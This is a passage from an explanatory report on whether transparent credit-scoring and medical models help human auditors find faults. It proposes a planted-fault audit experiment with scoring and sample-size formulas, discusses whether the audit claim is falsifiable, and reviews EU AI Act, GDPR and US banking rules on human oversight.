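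- The bank's software records a missing income as $40,000, mostly for people who repaid, so the model favours applicants with that income.
- One column counts calls from debt collectors, which the bank makes only after a borrower falls behind. The model looks accurate on past loans but can't use this information for new applicants.
- Borrowers on a hardship plan default less because the bank has cut their payments, so the model treats hardship as a good sign. This is the loan equivalent of the asthma problem.
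- The bank has mislabelled repaid loans as defaults, but only for self-employed people under 25.

Planting a fault in the data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should change the relevant inputs and measure how far the predictions move, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags. If the GAM has learned a fault strongly and the black box only weakly, the comparison would be unfair.

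Some auditors should also get a model without planted faults, so that researchers can count false alarms. All auditors should know in advance that their model may have no planted fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an earlier design in which people choose between two models with similar accuracy, only one of which has a bug.

### Scoring the auditors

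A hit means the auditor names a planted fault and says which input or group of applicants it affects. General unease wouldn't count, though it did in the 2020 study. A false alarm means the auditor reports a fault in a part of the model where the researchers have checked and found none.

Hits alone would reward people who object to everything. Psychologists deal with this by calculating a measure of discrimination called d′:

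d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Auditors with a 50% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate have a d′ of 1.28, while auditors with a 70% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate have a d′ of 0.78. The second group finds more faults but is worse at telling faults from sound parts of the model.

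The researchers need to measure time separately, because Kaur and colleagues found in 2024 that people with ready-made plots finished much sooner. The researchers could set a four-hour limit and record when each auditor reports each fault. This would show whether the GAM helps people find more faults or just the same ones earlier.

The last measure is the quality of the repair. Auditors could edit a curve, correct the data or retrain the model, and the researchers would then calculate how much of the damage each auditor had undone:

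repair score = (E_faulty − E_repaired) / (E_faulty − E_clean)

E is the error rate on correct records from the applicants the fault affects. The three versions are the model with the fault, the auditor's repaired model, and a model trained without the fault. If their error rates are 14%, 11% and 10%, the repair score is 3/4. A negative score means the auditor made the model worse.

The pneumonia researchers couldn't calculate such a score, but researchers who plant a fault can if they keep a correct version of the data. They would need simulated outcomes for the hardship plan, since ordinary loan records don't show what would have happened without the lower payments.

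### How many auditors would it take?

Suppose 30% of auditors find a given fault in the explained black box and 50% find it in the GAM. That 20-point gap is the same as the invented advantage in the earlier calculation of what an audit could be worth. The usual formula for the number of people per group, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

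where p1 and p2 are the two detection rates and p is their average. With 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

Three groups would need 279 auditors, or 93 in each. Comparing every pair of groups, with a correction for making three comparisons, would take about 125 per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% versus 50%, would take nearly 390 per group. The 2020 study had five or six people per tool.

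Giving each auditor several faults to find would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion. A careful auditor will tend to find more of everything, so four results from one person carry less information than one result from each of four people. A common approximation is:

auditors per group = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here m is the number of faults per auditor, and ρ measures how similar one auditor's results are across faults, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four faults per auditor, the study needs 93 × 1.6 / 4, or about 38 auditors per group, if ρ is 0.2, and 59 if ρ is 0.5.

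Finding one fault may also make people more alert to others, or convince them they have finished. The researchers could vary which fault is easiest to find, or put each fault in a separate model, which takes longer. Four faults are also a small sample of what can go wrong with a loan model, however many auditors take part.

### Why nobody has an easy way to run it

Qualified people are scarce. When Naqvi and colleagues first advertised their study, they got 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most respondents turned out to know much less than their scores suggested and to be using generative AI during the study. The team changed its recruitment methods and got 290 new responses, 108 of them from qualified people. At that rate, finding 279 auditors would take about 750 responses, even if everyone who qualified took part. At four hours each, the audits alone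 would take more than 1,100 hours of expert time.

Data scientists are easier to recruit than credit specialists, but they may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad curve. Without a physician's knowledge that asthma is dangerous, a programmer might have accepted the asthma curve. Auditors could work in pairs, one from each field, as they do in many real reviews. This would double the number of people needed, because each pair produces only one set of results.

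The choice of faults can decide which kind of model does better. If a fault affects one input, it may appear as an obvious kink in a GAM's curve. The mislabelled loans of young self-employed people involve two inputs, and a GAM without a term for that pair can't represent the fault fully, though a black box might learn it. Researchers who like GAMs could therefore bias the study unintentionally by choosing faults that GAMs display well. It would be safer to draw faults at random from a list of real incidents that supporters of both kinds of model have approved beforehand.

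The instructions also matter. In the 2020 study, the questions pointed to the affected inputs, and in the image experiments, a warning changed the ratings of people who used concept scores. Auditors should start with no hint about the type of fault. A second round could name a suspect input to show how much of any advantage comes from knowing where to look.

A fair comparison also needs a strong explanation method to compare with the GAM. Explanation methods vary in quality, so the researchers should choose among them before the experiment begins. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) shows one way to choose for image models, by testing how faithful each method is on a model with a known spurious correlation. The auditors would also need training in the tools they receive, because few people in the 2020 survey understood the plots.

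A group given placebo explanations would be a poor substitute for the group given only behavioural tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people who saw uninformative explanations predicted an image classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw none. People given a GAM could therefore do better than a placebo group even if the GAM didn't help them.

The hardest choice is which black box to use. A GAM and a set of boosted trees will make somewhat different predictions, so a difference in results might come from those predictions rather than from transparency. To avoid this, the researchers could hide the GAM's curves from one group and let them study only its outputs, as the apartment experiments hid the weights of a linear model. That would isolate the value of reading the curves. But a hidden GAM is easier to test than a real black box, because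 each input mostly has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. A lender choosing between products needs the comparison with a real black box, so a thorough study would include both comparisons.

### Which result would count against the audit claim?

The claim that transparency helps qualified auditors find and repair faults would be in doubt if auditors with the GAM found no more faults than auditors with the explained black box, raised as many false alarms, took as long and made no better repairs. If people with behavioural tests alone did as well as both groups, auditing would give the lender no reason to pay for either the GAM or the explanation tools. A higher hit rate with the GAM would not support the claim if false alarms rose so much that d′ fell, or if auditors' edits made the model worse on average.

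As with the apartment experiments, a statistically non-significant difference would not be enough to show that auditors find "no more faults" with the GAM. With 93 auditors per group and detection rates of about 40% in both, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −14 to +14 points, which would rule out the 20-point advantage but not a 10-point one. If the two groups really are equal, the researchers would need about 375 auditors in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point advantage for the GAM.

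## Is a benefit that nobody has measured unfalsifiable?

The audit claim is falsifiable, even though no experiment has found the benefit its supporters rely on. A claim is unfalsifiable only if no possible observation would count against it, and the results of an experiment with planted faults could count against this one. A sceptic who calls the claim empty would do better to object to how its supporters respond when results go against them.

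### Four different complaints

| Complaint | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the claim | Credit analysts find more planted faults in the loan card than in a black box | Running the experiment |
| Testing the claim costs a lot | The card raises an analyst's chance of finding a fault by only a few percentage points | A bigger budget, or settling for a rougher answer |
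| Supporters change the claim after each bad result | The card helps loan officers, or if not them then analysts, or if not them then regulators | Saying in advance which result would make them give up |
| No observation could count against the claim | The card gives people a deeper understanding that need never affect what they do | Nothing, so supporters should restate it or drop it |

The audit claim is untested and would be expensive to test, but neither is a flaw in its logic.

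Papers in this field also usually lack user studies. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers indicated that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study. The 11% is rough, because the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The team suspects that cost and delay discourage machine-learning researchers from running user studies.

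### What does a failed prediction refute?

Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out. The prediction that loan officers who see the card will override more of its wrong scores meets this standard, because a trial might find that they override no more than before. Rudin and colleagues claim that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them. As it stands, that claim rules out very little, because it is consistent with trust rising, falling or staying the same. It becomes testable if it means that officers' trust will follow the card's accuracy more closely.

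Even a clear prediction depends on other assumptions. Suppose H is the claim that seeing the points helps an officer judge when to rely on the score. To get from H to better decisions (O), a researcher also has to assume that officers read the points (A1), that the display doesn't distract them (A2), and that the points give some clue to the score's errors (A3):

if H, A1, A2 and A3 are all true, then O

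O does not happen

so at least one of H, A1, A2 and A3 is false

After a null result, logic alone can't show whether H or an auxiliary assumption such as A2 is false. A supporter can therefore always keep H by blaming an auxiliary assumption. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) traces this problem through the work of Popper and the later philosopher Imre Lakatos.

Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably protect their central ideas in this way if the change predicted something new. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) gives the standard example. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unknown planet. They worked out where it should be, pointed their telescopes there and found Neptune. They later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit and never found it, but the proposal was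 still reasonable because they could test it by looking. A change that only protects the theory and predicts nothing new is ad hoc. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) points out that Lakatos did not abandon falsification, since researchers still need tests to tell the two kinds of change apart.

The apartment experiments are a good example of how to do this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights made people miss odd layouts. If so, a warning should reduce the harm, and it did.

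Supporters of transparent models also have explanations for the null results, some of which can be tested. If the problem was that the participants were lay people, experienced staff should do better with a readable algorithm, but the fashion company's staff did worse. If the problem was that the tasks were artificial, more realistic experiments should find larger benefits, but the fraud analysts' earlier benefit disappeared when researchers made the task more realistic. Neither result is decisive, because the fashion company's algorithms differed in other ways and the fraud analysts saw post hoc explanations. But supporters who offer these explanations should count each result as evidence against the explanation it tests.

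### Did supporters invent the audit claim after the null results?

The concern about unnoticed faults predates the apartment results, which first appeared in 2018. The pneumonia researchers chose a readable model in the 1990s because they feared faults that nobody had noticed, and Caruana and colleagues published a fuller account in 2015. In February 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability partly because a system may have biases that nobody thought of in advance. Their example was word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), in which people noticed a gender bias only after the fact.

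But the case for interpretable models never rested only on audits. In 2021, three years after those results appeared, Rudin and colleagues wrote that problems arise when data change and users can't troubleshoot a model in real time. They consider such troubleshooting much harder with a black box. They also argued that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because physicians can't understand the reasoning. Their survey deferred questions of human-computer interaction, although both claims depend partly on the answers.

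Someone who now defends transparent models only as a help to auditors has given up much of the benefit that Rudin and colleagues described, and should say so. Suppose a hospital lets its engineers read the curves and shows its doctors only a score. This may be sensible, and the engineers may catch the asthma problem, but the doctors will know no more about the reasoning behind a prediction than they would with a black box.

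By Lakatos's standard, the audit claim makes a new prediction, that auditors will find more planted faults if they can read the model. No experiment has yet confirmed this prediction. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains that, for Lakatos, a line of research can recover after a period without success, but he set no deadline for the recovery. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) objects that his rules can make it rational either to give up or to carry on.

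Supporters would therefore have to decide for themselves what result would make them drop the audit claim. They could agree to drop it if a large enough trial with qualified auditors rules out an advantage above a margin fixed beforehand. Without such a commitment, they could always explain a null result by saying that the auditors were too rushed or had the wrong training.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about post hoc explanations, arguing that vague terms let some defenders of the field stay "strategically flexible" when critics evaluate it. They exclude inherently interpretable models from this criticism, but "interpretable" is vague enough to allow the same flexibility.

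### Should people's behaviour decide what counts as interpretable?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would say that a benefit nobody has measured is unfalsifiable. In their view, researchers can't measure interpretability directly. They can only vary things such as the number of inputs or the visibility of the weights, and measure what people do. They write that what counts as interpretable "should be defined by user behavior", not by what appeals to the person who built the model.

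The ability to debug a model is one of the behaviours on their list, so this weakens the audit claim less than it seems to. But it does mean that a model can be interpretable for one task and not for another. Visible weights made the eight-input apartment model harder for participants to simulate, but the researchers used them to find the fault with bathrooms. Supporters who call a model interpretable should therefore say which task they mean.

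*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuition. One of its main targets is the heat map. It cites tests in which many methods produced nearly the same map before and after researchers reset all the neural network's parameters. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Edges catch people's attention, so a map could look convincing whether or not it reflected anything about the network.

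A GAM can't fail in this way, because its curves are the model and changing the model changes them. But Leavitt and Morcos also call for controlled experiments with people whenever a method is meant to inform people, and that requirement should apply to GAMs too.

They also show how to turn a vague hypothesis into a strong one in four stages, using an example about single neurons. The audit claim could go through the same stages:

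| Stage | Version of the audit claim |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Readable models are the foundation of good auditing |
| Weak | If readable models help auditors, somebody should have found a fault by reading one |
| Average | If reading the curves helps auditors, they should find fewer planted faults when researchers hide the curves |
| Strong | If reading the curves helps, hiding them should matter most for faults that distort one curve and least for faults that no curve shows. If the real benefit comes from checking inputs one at a time, auditors who have a black box and a checklist should do just as well |

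The asthma story supports only the weak version. Leavitt and Morcos warn that showing that something exists is usually weak evidence, and one success doesn't show how often readers of a GAM miss a fault or how often someone auditing a black box would have caught it. The strong version includes a rival explanation, so even a null result would be informative. If auditors with a checklist did as well as auditors with the curves, a lender could keep its black box and adopt the checklist.

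Single audit findings are much easier to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's internal workings is a reliable basis for repairs only if someone could in principle disprove it. An analyst who says the loan card penalises short credit histories can lengthen the history on one application and see whether the score falls. Nobody has tested whether readable models lead auditors to more of these findings.

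### Could lenders and hospitals get the benefits another way?

The philosopher Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* that the black-box problem is misconceived. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan sees interpretability as a means to other goals and recommends working on those goals directly. A lender that wants to avoid discrimination could compare refusal rates between groups, and a lender that wants its model to work in a new region could test it there.

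If Krishnan is right that transparency is only a means to other ends, the case for transparent models is easier to falsify, because another method might serve those ends better. To find out, a lender would have to compare reading the scorecard with the best set of tests it could run on a black box. A trial that gave auditors no way to test the black box would be weak evidence.

The best reply comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue that people often can't write down everything they want from a system. Nobody can test directly for a fault that hasn't occurred to anyone. But experimenters can plant a fault and test whether transparency helps auditors who don't know about it to find it. The claim could easily become unfalsifiable, though, if supporters defined the faults that transparency finds as impossible to anticipate and so impossible to study.

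Experimenters won't think of every fault either. To study the faults they miss, researchers could follow lenders that use each kind of model and count the serious faults found after launch. The results would be hard to interpret. Careful lenders may prefer readable models, which would make those models look safer than they are. People may also notice more faults in a readable model because they can read it, which would make it look worse. A supporter of readable models could still say in advance what pattern to expect.

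### Which claims need a user study?

Some claims about transparent models don't need a user study. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list "Every XAI Paper Needs Human Studies" among the field's misconceptions. They separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. Philosophy and mathematics can answer the first, but the second requires well-designed studies with people. They add that researchers need some answer to the first question before they run experiments, because the number of possible explanations is unlimited.

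Showing that 2 + 1 − 1 explains the loan applicant's score doesn't require a user study, but a lender that says this explanation helps her needs evidence from applicants. Freiesleben and König also say that every explanation technique should serve some purpose, and that its inventors should show, or at least clearly motivate, how it does so. A supporter of interpretable models who never specified what an auditor was supposed to gain would not meet that standard.

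Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, divide claims by the way someone could refute them:

- **Analytical:** "The card adds the same two points for a missed payment, whatever the applicant's other answers." Anyone can check this by reading the card.
- **Empirical:** "No five-line card can match our black box." A lender can test this on its own loans.
- **Epistemic:** "Loan officers can predict what the card will do with a new applicant." This needs a user study.

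Under this division, Rudin's argument about faithfulness is analytical, so user studies cannot refute it. No result about apartment prices could show that the card computes something other than what is written on it. But the claim that analysts who read the card find more faults is about people, so a user study could count against it.

Formal judgments of interpretability also depend partly on facts about people. Barbiero and colleagues say that researchers can settle formally how interpretable a model is once they have chosen their premises about the user. One premise is that the model should combine its inputs only in ways the user can follow in practice. Whether someone can follow eight weights depends on the person, and participants in the apartment experiments mostly could not. Another premise is that each concept must mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model. Barbiero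 and colleagues note that this is simply assumed for linear models and decision trees. If the loan card uses household income and the officer thinks it uses personal income, the officer can check every sum and still misunderstand the score.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer reviewers a checklist that includes whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. The colleagues include Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of transparent models, and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the apartment experiments that produced the best-known null result, so the two agree on at least this much. They criticize post hoc methods and say that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but there's no good reason to ask the question about a SHAP plot and not about a GAM.

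In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, yet 44% of respondents had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Satisfied users of GAMs may not know how to check either, so their satisfaction is no substitute for an experiment.

### What if people are simply owed reasons?

Some supporters would want a readable loan card even if it never improved any decision. They may believe that a lender owes a refused applicant the real reason for the refusal, or that a city that ranks welfare claims by a rule should let residents read the rule. No user study can refute these beliefs, because they are about what institutions ought to do, not what people will do. The beliefs are still meaningful, but they need a moral argument, which neither the asthma curve nor a successful audit trial would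 supply.

One such argument is that if a lender harms someone by refusing her a loan, it should be prepared to defend its rule to her. She can't properly challenge that defence if the lender describes only an approximation of the rule. So the lender should use rules it can state exactly, which favours the card over a black box with a post hoc explanation.

An obvious objection is that stating a rule doesn't justify it. Freiesleben and König, who credit Krishnan with the point, distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. An applicant can learn from the card that making three other loan applications added a point to her risk score, but not why that is fair. A lender with a black box could offer a different kind of justification, for instance that the model is the most accurate one available and has passed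 tests for bias. With the card, the applicant at least has a specific rule to dispute.

It's also unclear whether the reasons have to come from the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical defence of some interpretable models in medicine, Grote (2023) argues that making patients interpret explanations of a model's output burdens them too much. He would rather they learn how the model works in general from a consent form or a doctor. That might satisfy a duty to patients without a readable model, although he also thinks it can be morally wrong for a doctor to choose a treatment while knowing nothing about the factors behind a prediction.

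A lender also has duties besides giving reasons. If a black box would approve more of the people who can repay, those people have a claim too. When the scorecard wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, a clear explanation doesn't make up for the lost loan.

Experiments can still matter here, depending on what the lender owes. If it owes applicants reasons they can use, posting the card to a refused applicant may not be enough, because many lay people struggled with "what if" questions about models they could see in full. If the lender only has to publish the rule so that lawyers and journalists can examine it, those results matter much less. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that policymakers may want transparency on ethical grounds, to be assured that a judicial model doesn't use race or proxies for it. But whether reading the model justifies that assurance is a factual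 question, and a proxy may not be obvious to someone reading it.

### Who has to prove their case?

Rudin and colleagues write that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across a whole data science project. Even if they are right, there is also no experimental evidence that readable models make auditors better at finding faults. If a lack of evidence weakens the case for black boxes, it must also weaken the case for transparent models.

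A fairer rule is that whoever asks other people to bear a cost should show what they get for it. How much supporters have to prove then depends on how much accuracy the transparent model gives up. Take again the imaginary lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year with a fault that makes 2% of them wrong. Let c be the extra share of decisions that the transparent model gets wrong because it is less accurate, and let g be the increase in the auditor's chance of finding and repairing the fault. The lender breaks even when:

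100,000 × 0.02 × g = 100,000 × c

g = c / 0.02

| Extra wrong decisions with the transparent model | Increase in the auditor's chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 0.1% (100 a year) | 5 percentage points |
| 0.4% (400 a year) | 20 percentage points |
| 1% (1,000 a year) | 50 percentage points |
| 2% (2,000 a year) | 100 percentage points |

In the last row, the auditor would have to go from never catching the fault in a black box to always catching it in the transparent model. The calculation treats all wrong decisions as equally bad and includes only one fault. Auditing would be more valuable if the model had several hidden faults.

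If a transparent model loses almost no accuracy, a lender can reasonably choose it without waiting for an experiment, because even a small chance of a better audit would be worth having. The model may have other drawbacks, though. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable models can be much harder to create, partly because building one tends to expose data problems that slow the project down. And a lender that shows the card's points to its loan officers and promises better decisions needs evidence for that promise even if the card is perfectly accurate, because experiments have found that visible weights can do harm.

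If the transparent model is substantially less accurate, its supporters have to show that its benefit is large enough to make up for the difference, and an anecdote about asthma isn't enough evidence. Some philosophers of medicine go further and argue that accuracy should take priority over explainability. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if there is good evidence that the drugs work, and on this view hospitals should treat models the same way.

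Grote replies that a model's measured accuracy doesn't carry over to new settings as well as a drug's effects do. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on things like text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. So the seller of a black box also has to show that its lead in accuracy will hold in the hospital that buys it. But Grote also says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in a new setting, so a hospital would have to test both models on its own patients rather than assume that the transparent one will keep its accuracy better.

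The imaginary lender is in a similar position. It can estimate c by running both models on its own recent loans, but for now it can only guess at g. If c is 1%, a guess about g is a poor reason to make another thousand wrong decisions a year.

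## What do the null results mean for legal duties of human oversight?

The null results weaken an assumption behind the European Union's rules on human oversight: that people who can interpret a model's output will use it better. They matter much less for rules that rely on experts to examine a whole model, because no participant in the experiments did that.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring. Providers develop these systems and put them on the market or into use, while deployers use them in their work. A bank that builds its own credit score is both. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the wording below comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

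Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require an inherently interpretable model.

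Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
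- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system is working, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Finally, Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, and of the decision's main elements, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the official text.

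| Duty | Kind of use it assumes | Relevant findings |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: interpret the output and use it appropriately | Mostly case-level, though accuracy figures also help a deployer decide whether to use the model at all | People predicted a short clear model's output better, but did not rely on it more closely |
| Article 14: resist automation bias, interpret and override | Case-level | Visible weights made lay people worse at correcting a large error, unless they saw a warning |
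| Article 14: understand limits and watch for anomalies | Mostly model-level, during use | Almost none |
| Article 26: competent staff, and monitoring by the deployer | Case-level for the staff, model-level for the monitoring | Experienced fashion staff did worse with a readable algorithm, though it differed in other ways |
| Article 86: explain a decision to the person affected | Case-level, for a lay person | Many lay people struggled with "what if" questions |

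Article 13 pairs interpreting a system's output with using it appropriately, but in the apartment experiments, participants who understood the model better did not use it better. A provider could therefore show that loan officers understand its score perfectly and still have no evidence that they use it well.

The duty about automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. An officer can know about automation bias and still not know which files the score has got wrong. In the fourth apartment experiment, the warning that helped people was about one particular apartment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness is enough and suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI.

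The law requires stricter oversight when a system identifies people from biometric data such as faces. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer catches 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The second reviewer adds almost nothing, however, if the same resemblances mislead them both.

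### The duties have not started yet

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to take effect for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

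Article 86 has not been postponed, but the rule that decides which systems are high-risk has, so it's unclear what a refused applicant could demand before December 2027.

A high-risk system that is already in use when the duties begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage the repairs that are supposed to be a main benefit of readable models. A lender that refits its old scorecard to fix a fault may bring the card under the full Act, when it could have kept the exemption by leaving the fault alone. The amendment doesn't specify whether changing a few points on the card would count as significant.

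One reason for the delay was that harmonised standards were late. These are technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed, and told the European Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates.

Providers don't yet have an agreed test of whether people can "effectively" oversee a system. A standard could supply one by requiring trials with the people who will do the job, or it could require only a list of interface features and brief training on automation bias. The user studies are a good argument for trials, since features that sound helpful have repeatedly failed to help.

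According to Eduverse, breaching a provider's duties or Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Article 86 is not among the provisions listed for these fines, so the penalty for ignoring a refused applicant's request for an explanation may depend on national law.

### Is handing over the formula enough?

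The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate, and the parties then disputed what information the agency had to hand over.

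An expert appointed by a second Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earn the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced over twelve months.

The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she might not understand it. But the Austrian court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

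The agency couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not giving an explanation. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

The judges reasoned from the law's purpose, which is to let people contest decisions. They cited no experiments, but the user studies support them. People who saw all eight weights of the apartment model predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none, so complete disclosure can make a reader worse at predicting what the model will do.

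A lender could argue that the loan card from the start of this report needs no further explanation, because the judgment concerns complex formulas and the card has five lines of whole numbers. It would be safer to add a sentence: "If your debt payments had been below 40% of your income, you would have scored 1 and received the loan." This gives the applicant the answer to a "what if" question, and many lay people got such questions wrong when they had to work them out themselves.

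A lender with a black box could write a similar sentence by changing one input and running the model again, so the ruling doesn't oblige anyone to use a transparent model. It may still favour one, because the explanation has to describe the procedure actually applied. An approximate account of a black box might not meet that requirement, and Rudin makes a similar complaint about post hoc explanations. Sometimes, too, a black box's refusal would change only if several inputs changed together, which is hard to describe well in a short sentence.

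### American banks and "effective challenge"

US banking supervisors put more weight on experts who examine the model itself. Their main guidance was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the same text in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and at the same time withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

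The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They work on the model from its development onwards, so this is model-level audit almost by definition.

The guidance divides the checking of a model, which it calls validation, into three parts:

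| Part of validation | What the bank does | Where a readable model could help |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, assumptions and choice of data | Experts can question each line or curve |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares predictions with what happened | Little; this works for any model |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change | Experts may see sooner which line has gone out of date |

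Outcomes analysis has the advantage of not depending on anyone's ability to read the model. But it would have missed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, whose predictions were accurate for patients who got intensive care. To catch such a fault, somebody has to ask why the model makes a prediction and what will happen when people act on it. The guidance allows for this by mentioning "interpretability measures" and comparisons with other models as practical ways to examine a model whose theory is hard to evaluate.

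The null results give little reason to doubt effective challenge, but they don't support it either. The guidance has no clause directing banks to measure how many faults their experts miss. A bank could measure this by planting faults and counting how many the experts find.

The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

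It may not even cover the simplest transparent models. A "model" here is a *complex* quantitative method, and the definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A points card that managers drew up by hand would probably fall outside it. The loan card is harder to classify, because an algorithm chose its points from past data but using it takes only a few additions. If banks treat such cards as exempt, experts may challenge them less than other models, even though they are the easiest to challenge.

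### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask of them.
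3. The oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place.
4. But it makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

He based this on a survey of government policies. The final version, whose abstract appears in *Algorithmics* (2022), covers 41 policies. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. More recently, in a newspaper interview quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, he has pointed to working conditions, saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

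The null results only partly support the second step. They mostly concern whether showing people a model's workings improves their decisions, while Green claims that people oversee algorithms badly whatever they see. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and their larger 2026 analysis support him better. Both found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But few of those people were legally appointed overseers, and nobody can yet observe overseers working under Article 14.

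Defenders of the AI Act can reply to the fourth step by citing the Act's text. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a system that people can't oversee breaks the law even if someone is assigned to oversee it. This reply is good if somebody checks that the oversight is effective, but among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and has an obvious interest in concluding that its overseers are effective.

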